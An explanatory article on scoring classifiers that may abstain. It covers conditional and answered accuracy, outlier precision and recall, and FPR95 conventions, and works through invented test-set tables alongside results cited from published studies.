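# Metrics for classifiers that may abstain: conditional accuracy, outlier precision and recall, and the weighted combined error

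## Classifiers that may abstain, and the counts behind the metrics

A classifier with a reject option is a machine learning model that gives each input either one of a fixed set of labels or no label at all. An ordinary classifier always gives a label, so a network trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence. Where a wrong label has serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis, it can be better to abstain and pass the input to a person. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970.

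An ordinary classifier can only be right or wrong. One that may abstain is harder to score because it can also fail by answering an input that has no right answer, or by abstaining on an input it would have labelled correctly. The common metrics each count some of these failures and miss others, so it helps to start with the inputs and the possible outcomes for each.

### Inliers, outliers and the rejector

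An *inlier*, or in-distribution (ID) input, comes from the same distribution as the training data and has one of the known labels. An *outlier*, or out-of-distribution (OOD) input, comes from a different distribution, and none of the known labels is correct for it. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a car shown to a network that classifies kinds of pet. Researchers sometimes drop the condition on labels. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used noise-corrupted copies of ordinary test images as the outliers in one test. Those images do not meet the strict definition, under which any label given to an outlier is wrong, because "tiger" is still the correct label for a noisy image of a tiger.

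The system consists of a classifier h, which maps an input x to a label h(x), and a *rejector* r, which determines whether the system outputs that label. When r(x) = 0, the system answers and the input is *accepted*; when r(x) = 1, it abstains and the input is *rejected*. Most rejectors compute a confidence score for the input and reject it if the score falls below a threshold. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the probability the network assigns to its top label. The *abstention rate* is the share of all test inputs that the system rejects, and *coverage* is the share it accepts.

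Each setting of the threshold gives one operating point. With a fixed classifier and a single score, raising the threshold can only add rejections. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use two scores, each with its own threshold, and accept an input only if it passes both. They also compute coverage over inliers alone, which differs from the coverage defined above whenever the test set contains outliers.

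A classifier may abstain because an inlier is hard to classify. In their survey, Hendrickx and colleagues call this ambiguity rejection. Sometimes the features do not determine the label because two classes overlap in that region of the input space. Sometimes the model family cannot express the true boundary, as when a straight line is fitted to a curved one. More training data fixes neither problem. A classifier may also abstain because the input is unlike anything in the training set, which Hendrickx and colleagues call novelty rejection. Its causes include situations the training data never covered, broken sensors, gradual drift, and inputs built to mislead the model. Novelty is slightly broader than being an outlier, since a doctored image can be novel and still have a correct label.

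The two reasons for abstaining require different information. Detecting a hard inlier depends on the probability of the top label given the input, while detecting an outlier depends on the probability of the input itself. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that most discriminative models, including standard neural networks, capture only the first, and that a density method such as the local outlier factor captures only the second. A model can therefore assign its top label a probability close to 1 for an input that it should reject, and the best possible rejection rule has to combine both kinds of information.

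### Three problems

*Selective classification* deals with hard inliers only. It assumes that every test input comes from the training distribution and looks for the least error among accepted inputs within an abstention budget b. In the version that Narasimhan and colleagues use:

minimise Pr(h(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 0 | inlier), subject to Pr(r(x) = 1 | inlier) ≤ b

Here y is the true label. Without the budget, a system could avoid all errors by rejecting everything. The quantity in this formula is the chance that a random inlier is both accepted and misclassified. An earlier formulation, by Geifman and El-Yaniv, divides this quantity by the share accepted to get the error rate among accepted inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues show that the two versions have the same optimal solution. When two rejectors accept equal shares, this is because dividing both errors by the same number changes their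 values but not their order.

*Outlier detection* drops the labels. It looks for the fewest accepted outliers within a budget of rejected inliers:

minimise Pr(r(x) = 0 | outlier), subject to Pr(r(x) = 1 | inlier) ≤ b

This problem does not depend on the classifier h, so rejecting an inlier uses the same amount of budget whether or not h would have labelled it correctly.

The combined problem goes by the name *selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, or SCOD. It charges for both kinds of bad answer:

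minimise (1 − c) · Pr(h(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 0 | inlier) + c · Pr(r(x) = 0 | outlier), subject to Pr(r(x) = 1) ≤ b

The user chooses the *outlier cost* c, which lies between 0 and 1. At c = 1 the combined error counts only accepted outliers, and at c = 0 it counts only misclassified inliers. According to Xia and Bouganis, an outlier detector should separate outliers from all inliers, whereas a SCOD system should separate correctly classified inliers from everything else. Rejecting an inlier therefore does no harm in SCOD if the classifier would have mislabelled it.

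The budget in the combined problem now covers all test inputs, and this brings in the *outlier share* π, the fraction of test inputs that are outliers. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prefer to require a minimum share of accepted inliers instead. Their reason shows up in the formula for coverage:

coverage = (1 − π) · (share of inliers accepted) + π · (share of outliers accepted)

Suppose a rejector accepts 90% of inliers and 30% of outliers. If a fifth of the inputs are outliers, coverage is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and the abstention rate is 22%. If half are outliers, coverage drops to 0.60 and the abstention rate rises to 40%, so the same rejector with the same threshold no longer meets a 25% limit on abstentions. Since π is usually unknown and often shifts over time, a limit on accepted inliers is more stable. Narasimhan and colleagues argue that total abstentions are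 more intuitive for a practitioner to limit. This seems right for anyone who has to staff a desk that reviews rejected inputs, because rejected outliers need review too. A third option, which Xia and Bouganis also considered, is to limit only the rejection of inliers that the classifier labels correctly.

### Six counts

On a finite test set, the probabilities become fractions computed from six counts: accepted inliers that were classified correctly, accepted inliers that were classified incorrectly, rejected inliers that would have been classified correctly, rejected inliers that would have been classified incorrectly, accepted outliers, and rejected outliers.

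The table uses an invented test set of 1,000 inputs, of which 800 are inliers and 200 are outliers. If the classifier answers everything, it labels 720 inliers correctly and 80 incorrectly. Only the threshold changes between rows, so these totals stay fixed and the rejected counts follow by subtraction. At a 20% abstention rate, the classifier accepts 695 correctly classified inliers, 45 misclassified inliers and 60 outliers. It therefore rejects 720 − 695 = 25 inliers that it would have classified correctly, 80 − 45 = 35 that it would have misclassified, and 200 − 60 = 140 outliers, for a total of 200 rejections.

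| Abstention rate | Accepted inliers, right | Accepted inliers, wrong | Accepted outliers | Rejected inliers, would have been right | Rejected inliers, would have been wrong | Rejected outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 720 | 80 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 715 | 65 | 120 | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| 20% | 695 | 45 | 60 | 25 | 35 | 140 |
| 40% | 565 | 20 | 15 | 155 | 60 | 185 |

As the system abstains more often, correct answers make up a larger share of what it rejects. The first 100 rejections remove 80 outliers, 15 errors and 5 correct answers. The next 100 remove 60 outliers, 20 errors and 20 correct answers. The 200 after that remove 45 outliers, 25 errors and 130 correct answers.

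Some of these counts are available only in a test, because a deployed system has no labels marking which inputs are outliers, and nobody knows whether the answers it withheld were correct. If the rejector filters inputs before they reach the classifier, the classifier never runs on the rejected ones. A tester then has to run it on the rejected inliers separately to count how many it would have classified correctly.

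Every metric for such a system has some of the six counts in its numerator and some in its denominator. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023), the preprint of Narasimhan and colleagues' paper, reports accuracy, precision and recall alongside the combined error, and all three are ratios of this kind. Other authors merge the counts first, so it helps to check what each merged category includes. Li and colleagues use "true accepts" (accepted inliers with the right label), "false accepts" (accepted outliers and accepted errors) and "false rejects" (all inliers that are not true accepts). In the 10% row these come to 715, 185 and 85. The 65 accepted errors deliberately count as both false accepts and false rejects, so that true accepts plus false accepts give the 900 accepted inputs, and true accepts plus false rejects give the 800 inliers.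 The sum of all three categories is not meaningful because it counts those errors twice.

One can also assign a loss to each outcome. In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) add three losses to the usual loss for a wrong label: one for rejecting an inlier, one for answering an outlier, and one for correctly rejecting an outlier. The third is smaller than the second. They concede that these losses are hard to set in practice because they often come in different units. Their model also assigns the same loss to a rejected inlier whether the withheld answer was right or wrong, so it merges two columns of the table.

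### Why accuracy or an outlier-detection score is not enough

Plain accuracy is computed as if the classifier answered every inlier, so it measures the classifier but not the rejector. In the invented example, it is 720 correct out of 800 in every row, because it doesn't depend on the threshold or the 200 outliers.

Outlier-detection scores have the opposite gap. The most common one, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly drawn outlier gets a more outlier-like score than a randomly drawn inlier. It depends on how the rejector ranks outliers against inliers, not on the class labels. In the 20% row, the classifier would have been right on 25 of the 60 rejected inliers. Shuffling the scores among the inliers could raise that 25 to 55 without changing the set of inlier scores, so AUROC and the number of accepted outliers would stay the same. But the system would then misclassify 75 accepted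 inliers instead of 45.

Franc and colleagues built such a case with synthetic one-dimensional data. They paired several rejectors with the same classifier, so accuracy was identical. One rejector ranked inputs only by how outlier-like they were, and another also used how uncertain the label was. Both reached an AUROC of 0.88. But when both had to accept at least 70% of inliers and at most 20% of outliers, the error on accepted inliers was 15.7% for the first and 13.3% for the second.

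The same thing happens with real networks, and the two plain scores can be misleading even when they agree. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. One had standard training, and the other used CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. With handwritten digits as the outliers, the CutMix network had the better AUROC and slightly higher accuracy, 77.8% against 77.3%. But its confidence scores were worse at separating its correct answers from its mistakes. When Li and colleagues scored accepted errors and accepted outliers together, the network with standard training did better.

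## Accuracy on the inputs the classifier answers

Papers measure how often a classifier's answers are right by dividing the number of correct answers by some total. They differ over which total to use, and several use the same name for different fractions.

### Two denominators

*Conditional accuracy* divides by the accepted inliers:

conditional accuracy = correct answers / accepted inliers

One minus conditional accuracy is the *selective risk*, the error rate among accepted inliers. Franc and colleagues define selective risk more broadly as the average loss on accepted inliers, which also suits tasks where some mistakes are worse than others. Their definition equals one minus conditional accuracy only when every wrong label has a loss of 1 and every right label has a loss of 0.

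*Answered accuracy* divides by everything the classifier answered, so every accepted outlier counts as an error:

answered accuracy = correct answers / all accepted inputs

On the invented test set of 1,000 inputs, the two measures come out as follows.

| Abstention rate | Correct answers | Accepted inliers | All accepted inputs | Conditional accuracy | Answered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
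| 0% | 720 | 800 | 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.720 |
| 10% | 715 | 780 | 900 | 0.917 | 0.794 |
| 20% | 695 | 740 | 800 | 0.939 | 0.869 |
| 40% | 565 | 585 | 600 | 0.966 | 0.942 |

The gap between conditional accuracy and answered accuracy narrows because the number of accepted outliers falls from 200 to 15. If the rejector in the 20% row had accepted all 200 outliers instead of 60, and had treated the inliers the same way, conditional accuracy would still be 0.939, because neither of its counts includes outliers. Answered accuracy would drop from 0.869 to 695/940, or 0.739.

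The names used in the literature don't reliably show which fraction a paper has computed. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* gives the formula for answered accuracy but calls it "inlier accuracy", which sounds like conditional accuracy. Its main test sets are half outliers, so even a classifier that labels every inlier correctly would score only 0.5 if it never abstained. A reader who mistook that score for conditional accuracy would think the classifier was very bad.

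Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, also divide by the number of accepted inputs. They count all errors in a single "selection risk" because, they argue, errors are rarely acceptable in high-stakes uses, whatever their source. One minus this risk equals answered accuracy only if all the unfamiliar test inputs are outliers in the strict sense. Some of theirs, such as noisy photographs, are not, because they still have a known label.

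A simple identity connects the two measures:

answered accuracy = conditional accuracy × share of accepted inputs that are inliers

In the 20% row, 740 of the 800 accepted inputs are inliers, and 0.939 × 0.925 = 0.869. Franc and colleagues give a formula for the second factor. If the rejector accepts a share φ of inliers and a share ρ of outliers, then

share of accepted inputs that are inliers = (1 − π)φ / ((1 − π)φ + πρ)

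Answered accuracy depends on the outlier share π. The rejector in the 20% row accepts 92.5% of inliers and 30% of outliers. With the same threshold, answered accuracy would be 0.923 if 5% of inputs were outliers and 0.709 if half were. Conditional accuracy would be 0.939 in both cases.

Answered accuracy is closer to what a user experiences, but a figure from a test set holds in deployment only if the outlier share is the same there. Conditional accuracy doesn't depend on the outlier share, but it doesn't measure how the classifier handles outliers. A tester who doesn't know the future outlier share can report conditional accuracy with φ and ρ, so that each user can calculate answered accuracy for their own π. When π is known, Franc and colleagues suggest minimising selective risk while requiring a minimum share of accepted inputs to be inliers. In their synthetic example, with that minimum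 at 90% and at least 70% of inliers accepted, the best rejector had a selective risk of 12.9%. By the identity, its answered accuracy was at least 0.9 × 0.871, or 0.78.

The measures can differ widely on real data. In *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026) describe a system that attributes malware to one of 12 known hacking groups or abstains. They report "selective accuracy", defined as accuracy over the classified samples only, which was 98% when every test sample came from a known group. They then removed one group, the Gorgon Group, from the training data but left its 193 samples in the test set. The system answered 47% of those samples, and selective accuracy fell to 81%. On the other groups, it answered 78% of samples instead of 79%. Dividing the share of known-group samples it labelled correctly by the share it answered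 gives a conditional accuracy of about 0.99 in both tests, so nearly all of the fall in selective accuracy came from the outliers it answered.

The largest test by Williams and colleagues is harder to interpret. It had 904 samples from known groups and 5,615 from 60 unseen groups, and they report a selective accuracy of 95%. The system answered 70% of the known-group samples (about 633) and wrongly answered 6% of the unseen-group samples (about 337). Even if all 633 known-group answers were right, answered accuracy would be only about 0.65. Conditional accuracy, worked out as before, is about 0.99. The published 95% matches neither measure, so it must use a different denominator. An analyst who took it to mean that 95% of the system's attributions were right would be badly misled, since about a third of them were for malware from groups it had never seen.

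### What a high accuracy leaves out

Both measures are ratios, so they do not depend on how many inputs the classifier answered. If we divide the accepted counts in the 20% row by five, the classifier gives 139 right answers, mislabels 9 inliers and accepts 12 outliers. Conditional accuracy is still 0.939 and answered accuracy 0.869, but the classifier now answers 160 inputs instead of 800.

Conditional accuracy rises whenever the classifier would have been less accurate on the newly rejected inliers than on the inliers it accepted before. Between the 20% and 40% rows, it would have been right on 130 of the 155 newly rejected inliers, or 84%. This is below the previous conditional accuracy of 93.9%, so conditional accuracy rises even though most of the discarded answers were correct. Answered accuracy follows the same rule with outliers included. It also rises, because only 130 of the 200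 newly rejected inputs would have received a correct answer.

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that handles text and images, 300 multiple-choice questions about videos and had it state its confidence in each answer. The system abstained when that confidence was below a threshold. Every question had a correct option, so there were no outliers and the two accuracies are equal. The counts below follow from the published error rates.

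| Confidence threshold | Answers given | Error rate | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 296 | 23.6% | 226 | 70 |
| 0.71 | 191 | 9.4% | 173 | 18 |
| 0.92 | 52 | 1.9% | 51 | 1 |

Raising the threshold to 0.71 gave up 53 right answers to avoid 52 wrong ones. Raising it again to 0.92 gave up another 122 right answers to avoid 17 wrong ones. The error rate falls at both steps, but it doesn't show how many right answers were lost. The second step is worth taking only if a wrong answer is at least about seven times as bad as a lost right one.

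In the extreme case, the system answers only the input it is most confident about. If that input is an inlier and the label is right, both accuracies equal 1, because neither formula penalizes the 999 abstentions. A high threshold does not guarantee this result, since the input may be an outlier or the label may be wrong, but a reasonably good confidence score will often produce it. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, concedes that a classifier that rejects everything would pass the paper's accuracy test, and therefore prefers the passing classifier that rejects the fewest inputs. Other researchers plot accuracy or error against coverage, or report the area under that curve.

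Accuracy after abstention also reflects the quality of both the classifier and the rejector. A conditional accuracy of 0.939 may come from a classifier that is right on 90% of inliers and a rejector that removes many of its mistakes. It may also come from a classifier that is right on 93.9% of inliers and a rejector that discards inliers at random, since random rejection leaves the expected accuracy unchanged. Measuring accuracy at zero abstention distinguishes the two cases. For the same reason, Liang and colleagues require a single fixed classifier when comparing confidence scores. Someone choosing between complete systems can reasonably compare different classifiers, but shouldn't attribute the whole difference in accuracy to the rejector.

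In tests with known groups only, Williams and colleagues compared two versions of their system with a classifier that always answers, and reported the changes in right and wrong attributions as well as the accuracy. The stricter version had a selective accuracy of 98% and answered 79% of samples. It made 87% fewer wrong attributions than the ordinary classifier and 14% fewer right ones. The more lenient version had a selective accuracy of 95% and answered 92% of samples, with 52% fewer wrong attributions and 3% fewer right ones. The stricter version has the higher selective accuracy, but an analyst who can tolerate some errors might well prefer the lenient one because it makes more right attributions.

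### Accuracy class by class

An average over accepted inputs gives the most weight to the classes that the classifier answers most often. Suppose the 800 inliers in the invented test set are 700 cats and 100 dogs. The table compares answering every input with the 20% row, and its totals match the earlier ones.

| True class | Inliers | Right if all answered | Accuracy if all answered | Accepted | Accepted and right | Accuracy among accepted |
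|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 700 | 675 | 0.964 | 690 | 675 | 0.978 |
| Dog | 100 | 45 | 0.450 | 50 | 20 | 0.400 |
| All | 800 | 720 | 0.900 | 740 | 695 | 0.939 |

Abstaining raises average accuracy from 0.900 to 0.939 but lowers accuracy on dogs from 0.45 to 0.40. The rejector rejects 25 dogs that the classifier would have labelled correctly and accepts 30 that the classifier labels as cats. Dogs are only 50 of the 740 accepted inliers, so they have little effect on the average. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that their own rejectors may similarly improve overall accuracy at the expense of small subgroups. They cite a finding by Jones and colleagues that rejecting inputs with a low top-label probability can widen existing accuracy gaps between groups.

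Accuracy can be measured for each class in two ways. For the class "dog", accuracy by true class is the fraction of accepted dogs that the classifier labelled "dog", and accuracy by predicted class is the fraction of accepted inputs labelled "dog" that are dogs. Schmaltz requires both to reach a chosen level, 0.95 in the experiments, for every class.

One of those experiments shows why both are needed. A small network trained on the internal representations of Phi-3.5, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, judged whether short statements were true or false. The test set had 245 statements, and the network answered only when its top probability was at least 0.95. On the statements it answered, its accuracy was 0.87 overall, 0.89 for those it labelled false and 0.87 for those it labelled true. By true class, however, its accuracy was 0.99 for true statements and 0.40 for false ones.

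The published shares imply about 100 accepted statements, of which 80 were true and 20 were false. The classifier labelled 79 of the true ones correctly but only 8 of the false ones. It labelled the other 12 false statements "true", which only slightly lowered the accuracy for that label because 79 true statements shared it. It used the label "false" only nine times and was right eight times. Checking accuracy only by predicted label would therefore not reveal that the classifier mislabelled most of the false statements it accepted.

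Breaking the results down by class can also reveal that a rejector never answers inputs from one class. Schmaltz's own method, applied to the same language model, accepted 12% of the statements, all of them true, and labelled every one correctly. Its average accuracy is therefore 1, and the table of results gives no accuracy for false statements. This is a serious limitation for a fact-checking tool, though Schmaltz argues that rejecting inputs is better than answering them with less than the promised accuracy.

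Accuracy by true class excludes outliers, but a tester can include accepted outliers in accuracy by predicted class because they receive a predicted label. In the cat and dog example, the classifier labels 35 accepted inliers "dog", and 20 of them are dogs, so accuracy for that label is 0.57. If the classifier also labeled 40 of the 60 accepted outliers "dog", accuracy would fall to 20/75, or 0.27. Outliers can cluster under one label in practice too. When Williams and colleagues left the Gorgon Group out of training, their system attributed many of the group's samples to a single known group, APT28. Williams and colleagues note that the Gorgon Group is thought to be based in Pakistan and APT28 in Russia, so these errors could seriously mislead an investigation.

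### Few accepted inputs and wide intervals

Accuracy measured on a test set is an estimate from a sample, and it becomes less certain as the classifier abstains more, because fewer accepted inputs remain. If the classifier accepts n inputs and its measured accuracy on them is p, the standard error is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). At the same measured accuracy, having a quarter as many accepted inputs doubles the standard error.

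The simplest 95% interval is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly when n is small and p is close to 1. With 47 right answers out of 50 it runs from 0.87 to 1.01, and no accuracy can exceed 1. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a classifier gets 47 of 50 inputs right, its accuracy is 0.940 and the confidence interval runs from 0.84 to 0.98. In the 40% row of the invented example, the classifier gets 565 of 600 accepted inputs right, an answered accuracy of 0.942, with an interval from 0.92 to 0.96. The accuracies are almost equal, but the interval for 50 inputs is nearly four times as wide.

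Ortiz leaves error rates based on fewer than 50 accepted inputs out of the analysis. This removes the least reliable rates, but a rate just above the cut-off can still be very uncertain. The 1.9% error rate at the strictest threshold in the table comes from one mistake in 52 answers. Its Wilson interval runs from 0.3% to 10%, so the true rate could plausibly be five times as high.

With even fewer answers, a perfect score means little. *CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that judges from video whether two lipid vesicles (tiny fluid-filled sacs) are still connected. In a pilot with 11 real cases, the system accepted eight and got them all right. The interval for eight out of eight runs from 0.68 to 1. The only disconnected pair was among the rejected cases, so a system that always answered "connected" would have done just as well on the accepted ones. The system did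 abstain on the one case that its classifier would have got wrong, but a single case is very little evidence.

Splitting results by class reduces the counts further. In Schmaltz's fact-checking experiment, the 0.40 accuracy on false statements is based on about 20 accepted inputs, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.61. The estimate is rough, but the whole interval is far below the required 0.95, so it is safe to conclude that the classifier failed on that class.

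Schmaltz also suggests that the rejector account for sample size. For each new input, the method estimates how many labelled examples in a held-out set are relevant to it. The fewer there are, the wider the error band around a measure of how close the input is to the training data. Using the cautious end of that band lowers the system's confidence, which makes it more likely to abstain when there are few relevant examples. Schmaltz recommends this for real applications but left it out of the main experiments.

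These intervals also assume that the tester fixed the threshold before looking at the test results. Someone who tries many thresholds and reports the one with the best accuracy will tend to pick one whose accuracy is high partly by chance, and the interval does not account for that. Williams and colleagues raise this concern about an earlier malware study by Rani and colleagues, who chose the threshold that gave the highest precision on the test set. Jhawar and colleagues chose their threshold on separate validation data.

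When the classifier accepts nothing, both accuracies are undefined because they are zero divided by zero. If it accepts only outliers, conditional accuracy is still undefined, but answered accuracy is 0. Franc and colleagues therefore define selective risk only when the rejector accepts some inliers. Schmaltz prints an "R", for "rejected", in place of a number, and Ortiz records a missing value. Jhawar and colleagues instead set the selective risk to 0, the best possible score. This makes little difference in their main experiments, where they aim to accept 80% or 90% of inputs. A missing value is safer when averaging over many datasets or thresholds, because with their rule a system would get a perfect score each time it accepted nothing.

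## Precision and recall of abstentions on outliers

Accuracy describes the inputs that a classifier answers. To judge its abstentions, researchers usually count the rejected outliers and divide by one of two totals:

OOD precision = rejected outliers / all rejected inputs

OOD recall = rejected outliers / all outliers

The invented test set of 1,000 inputs gives these values:

| Abstention rate | Rejected inputs | Rejected outliers | OOD precision | OOD recall | Share of inliers rejected |
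|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| 20% | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.075 |
| 40% | 400 | 185 | 0.46 | 0.925 | 0.269 |

If precision is high, the people who review rejected inputs mostly see outliers. High recall means that the classifier labels few of the outliers it receives.

Either measure is easy to maximise alone. A system that abstains on everything has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.20, the outlier share. A system that abstains only on one clear outlier has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/200, or 0.005. Neither measure depends on the labels, so both would still be 0.70 in the 20% row if the classifier had mislabelled every inlier it accepted. All 60 rejected inliers lower precision, including the 35 that the classifier would have got wrong, though rejecting those may not be a mistake.

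Recall cannot fall as the threshold rises, because a higher threshold only adds rejections. Precision falls whenever outliers are rarer among the newly rejected inputs than among those already rejected. In the example, outliers make up a smaller share of the new rejections at each step, and only 22.5% of the last 200. That is still three times the share expected from random rejection, since only 60 of the 800 inputs accepted before that step were outliers. Precision can also rise if a rejector first rejects a few blurry inliers and only then reaches the outliers.

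### How the abstention rate ties them together

Precision times the abstention rate gives the number of rejected outliers as a share of all inputs. Recall times the outlier share π gives the same quantity, so

precision × abstention rate = recall × outlier share

In the 40% row, precision times the abstention rate (0.4625 × 0.40) and recall times the outlier share (0.925 × 0.20) both equal 0.185. When the abstention rate equals the outlier share, precision and recall must be equal, as they are in the 20% row.

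The identity also limits both precision and recall. Because recall cannot exceed 1, precision cannot exceed the outlier share divided by the abstention rate. At 40% abstention this limit is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50, since at most 200 of the 400 rejected inputs can be outliers. The precision of 0.46 in that row is therefore close to the best possible, even though it looks poor. Because precision cannot exceed 1, recall cannot exceed the abstention rate divided by the outlier share. At 10% abstention this limit is also 0.50, and the rejector's recall is 0.40.

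In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, precision starts high and drops once the outliers run out and the rejector has to abstain on inliers. Half of the test inputs are outliers, so even a perfect detector would have a precision of 1 only up to 50% abstention, and 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 at 80%. Some of the drop would therefore appear for any method.

A rejector that picks inputs at random has an expected precision equal to the outlier share and an expected recall equal to the abstention rate. Rearranging the identity shows that precision and recall beat these baselines by the same factor:

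precision / outlier share = recall / abstention rate

The factor is 4 in the 10% row, 3.5 in the 20% row and 2.3 in the 40% row.

At a fixed abstention rate on a fixed test set, then, precision and recall carry the same information, because both depend only on the number of rejected outliers. If a second rejector caught 150 outliers instead of 140 at 20% abstention, its precision and recall would both be 0.75. A method with higher precision than a rival at that rate must also have higher recall, so reporting both does not show a second improvement. The F1 score, their harmonic mean, adds no information either. Precision and recall can rank two results differently only when the abstention rates differ. For example, the 10% row has higher precision but lower recall than the 40% row.

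The identity is also useful after deployment, when the abstention rate is known and reviewers can estimate precision by inspecting the rejected inputs. Since recall is at most 1, the outlier share must be at least precision times the abstention rate. With a precision of 0.70 and an abstention rate of 20%, for example, at least 14% of inputs are outliers. Estimating recall also requires checking a sample of the accepted inputs, because it depends on how many outliers were accepted.

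### The effect of the outlier share

Write R for recall and F for the share of inliers rejected. R uses only outliers and F uses only inliers, so at a fixed threshold neither depends on how many of each the test set contains. Precision mixes the two groups:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The denominator is the abstention rate. The table uses the rejector from the 20% row (R = 0.70, F = 0.075) and changes only the outlier share in a set of 10,000 inputs.

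| Outlier share | Rejected outliers | Rejected inliers | OOD precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3,500 | 375 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 1,400 | 600 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 140 | 735 | 0.16 |

The rejector separates outliers from inliers equally well in all three rows. When outliers are rare, though, the rejected inliers outnumber the rejected outliers, even if the rejector rejects only a small fraction of inliers and most outliers. To keep a precision of 0.70 at the same recall with 2% outliers, it would have to reject only about 0.6% of inliers instead of 7.5%.

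Benchmarks often contain far more outliers than that. *ProtoGCD* (2025), which presents a method for discovering new image categories, uses equal numbers of inliers and outliers in its detection tests. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which trains networks on example outliers, uses one outlier for every five inliers. The rejector in the table would have a precision of 0.90 in the first mix and 0.65 in the second, so precision cannot be compared across the two papers. Franc and colleagues use only measures that do not depend on π because the outlier shares in their benchmark data exceed one half, which they call unrealistically high. When three quarters of the inputs are outliers, as in one of the additional tests by Narasimhan and colleagues, even random rejection has an expected precision of 0.75.

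When outliers are rare, even a strong detector can have low precision, meaning that few of its abstentions fall on outliers. In one experiment in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, the inliers were CIFAR-100 photographs and the outliers were pictures of house numbers. The best rejector had an AUROC of 0.963 but had to reject 25.1% of inliers to catch 95% of outliers. With equal numbers of each, precision at that threshold is 0.79. If only 2% of inputs were outliers, it would be 0.07.

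As with answered accuracy, a user who knows R and F can work out precision for their own π. This assumes that outliers in deployment are about as easy to detect as those in the test, which is often doubtful. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, a detector that slightly alters each image and rescales the network's outputs before taking the top probability. With the threshold set to reject 5% of inliers, recall was 96% on TinyImageNet, a set of small everyday photographs, and 89% on scenes from the LSUN dataset, but only 49% on house numbers. A user therefore can't account for a different kind of outlier by adjusting π alone, because R also changes.

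### Papers that treat inliers as the positive class

In the textbook definitions, precision is the share of inputs classified as positive that are positive, and recall is the share of positives that the classifier finds. Their meaning here depends on which class a paper calls positive. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar and colleagues, 2023) treats outliers as the positive class, which gives OOD precision and OOD recall as defined above. Franc and colleagues treat inliers as the positive class, so their "precision" is the share of accepted inputs that are inliers, and their "recall" is the share of inliers that the rejector accepts.

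| Abstention rate | Precision, outliers positive | Recall, outliers positive | Precision, inliers positive | Recall, inliers positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | undefined | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.867 | 0.975 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| 40% | 0.46 | 0.925 | 0.975 | 0.731 |

As the system abstains more, precision falls under one convention and rises under the other. A reader who took the 0.975 in the 40% row as OOD precision would think that nearly all abstentions fell on outliers, when fewer than half did. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers using each convention, and some that never state which they use.

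The same problem affects the false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95, which many papers report. There are two versions:

- With outliers as positives, the tester sets the threshold so that the system rejects 95% of outliers, and reports the share of inliers it rejects. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in reinforcement learning, use this version.
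- With inliers as positives, the tester sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of inliers, and reports the share of outliers it accepts. *ProtoGCD* and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) use this one.

Interpolating between the rows of the invented example gives about 0.51 for the share of inliers rejected and 0.45 for the share of outliers accepted. Both are called FPR95, and lower is better for both, but they are measured on different inputs at different thresholds.

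A paper's choice of positive class does not always determine which version of FPR95 it uses. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, treats outliers as positive but measures FPR95 at the threshold where 95% of the inlier data is correctly classified. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, also treats outliers as positive when it computes precision, but its FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted. It gives the formula and warns that other studies report the reverse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey of recent methods, defines FPR95 as the share of outliers taken for inliers and then links it to "false alarms", although an accepted outlier is a missed alarm. It is safer to state which inputs are used to set the threshold and which are counted in the reported share.

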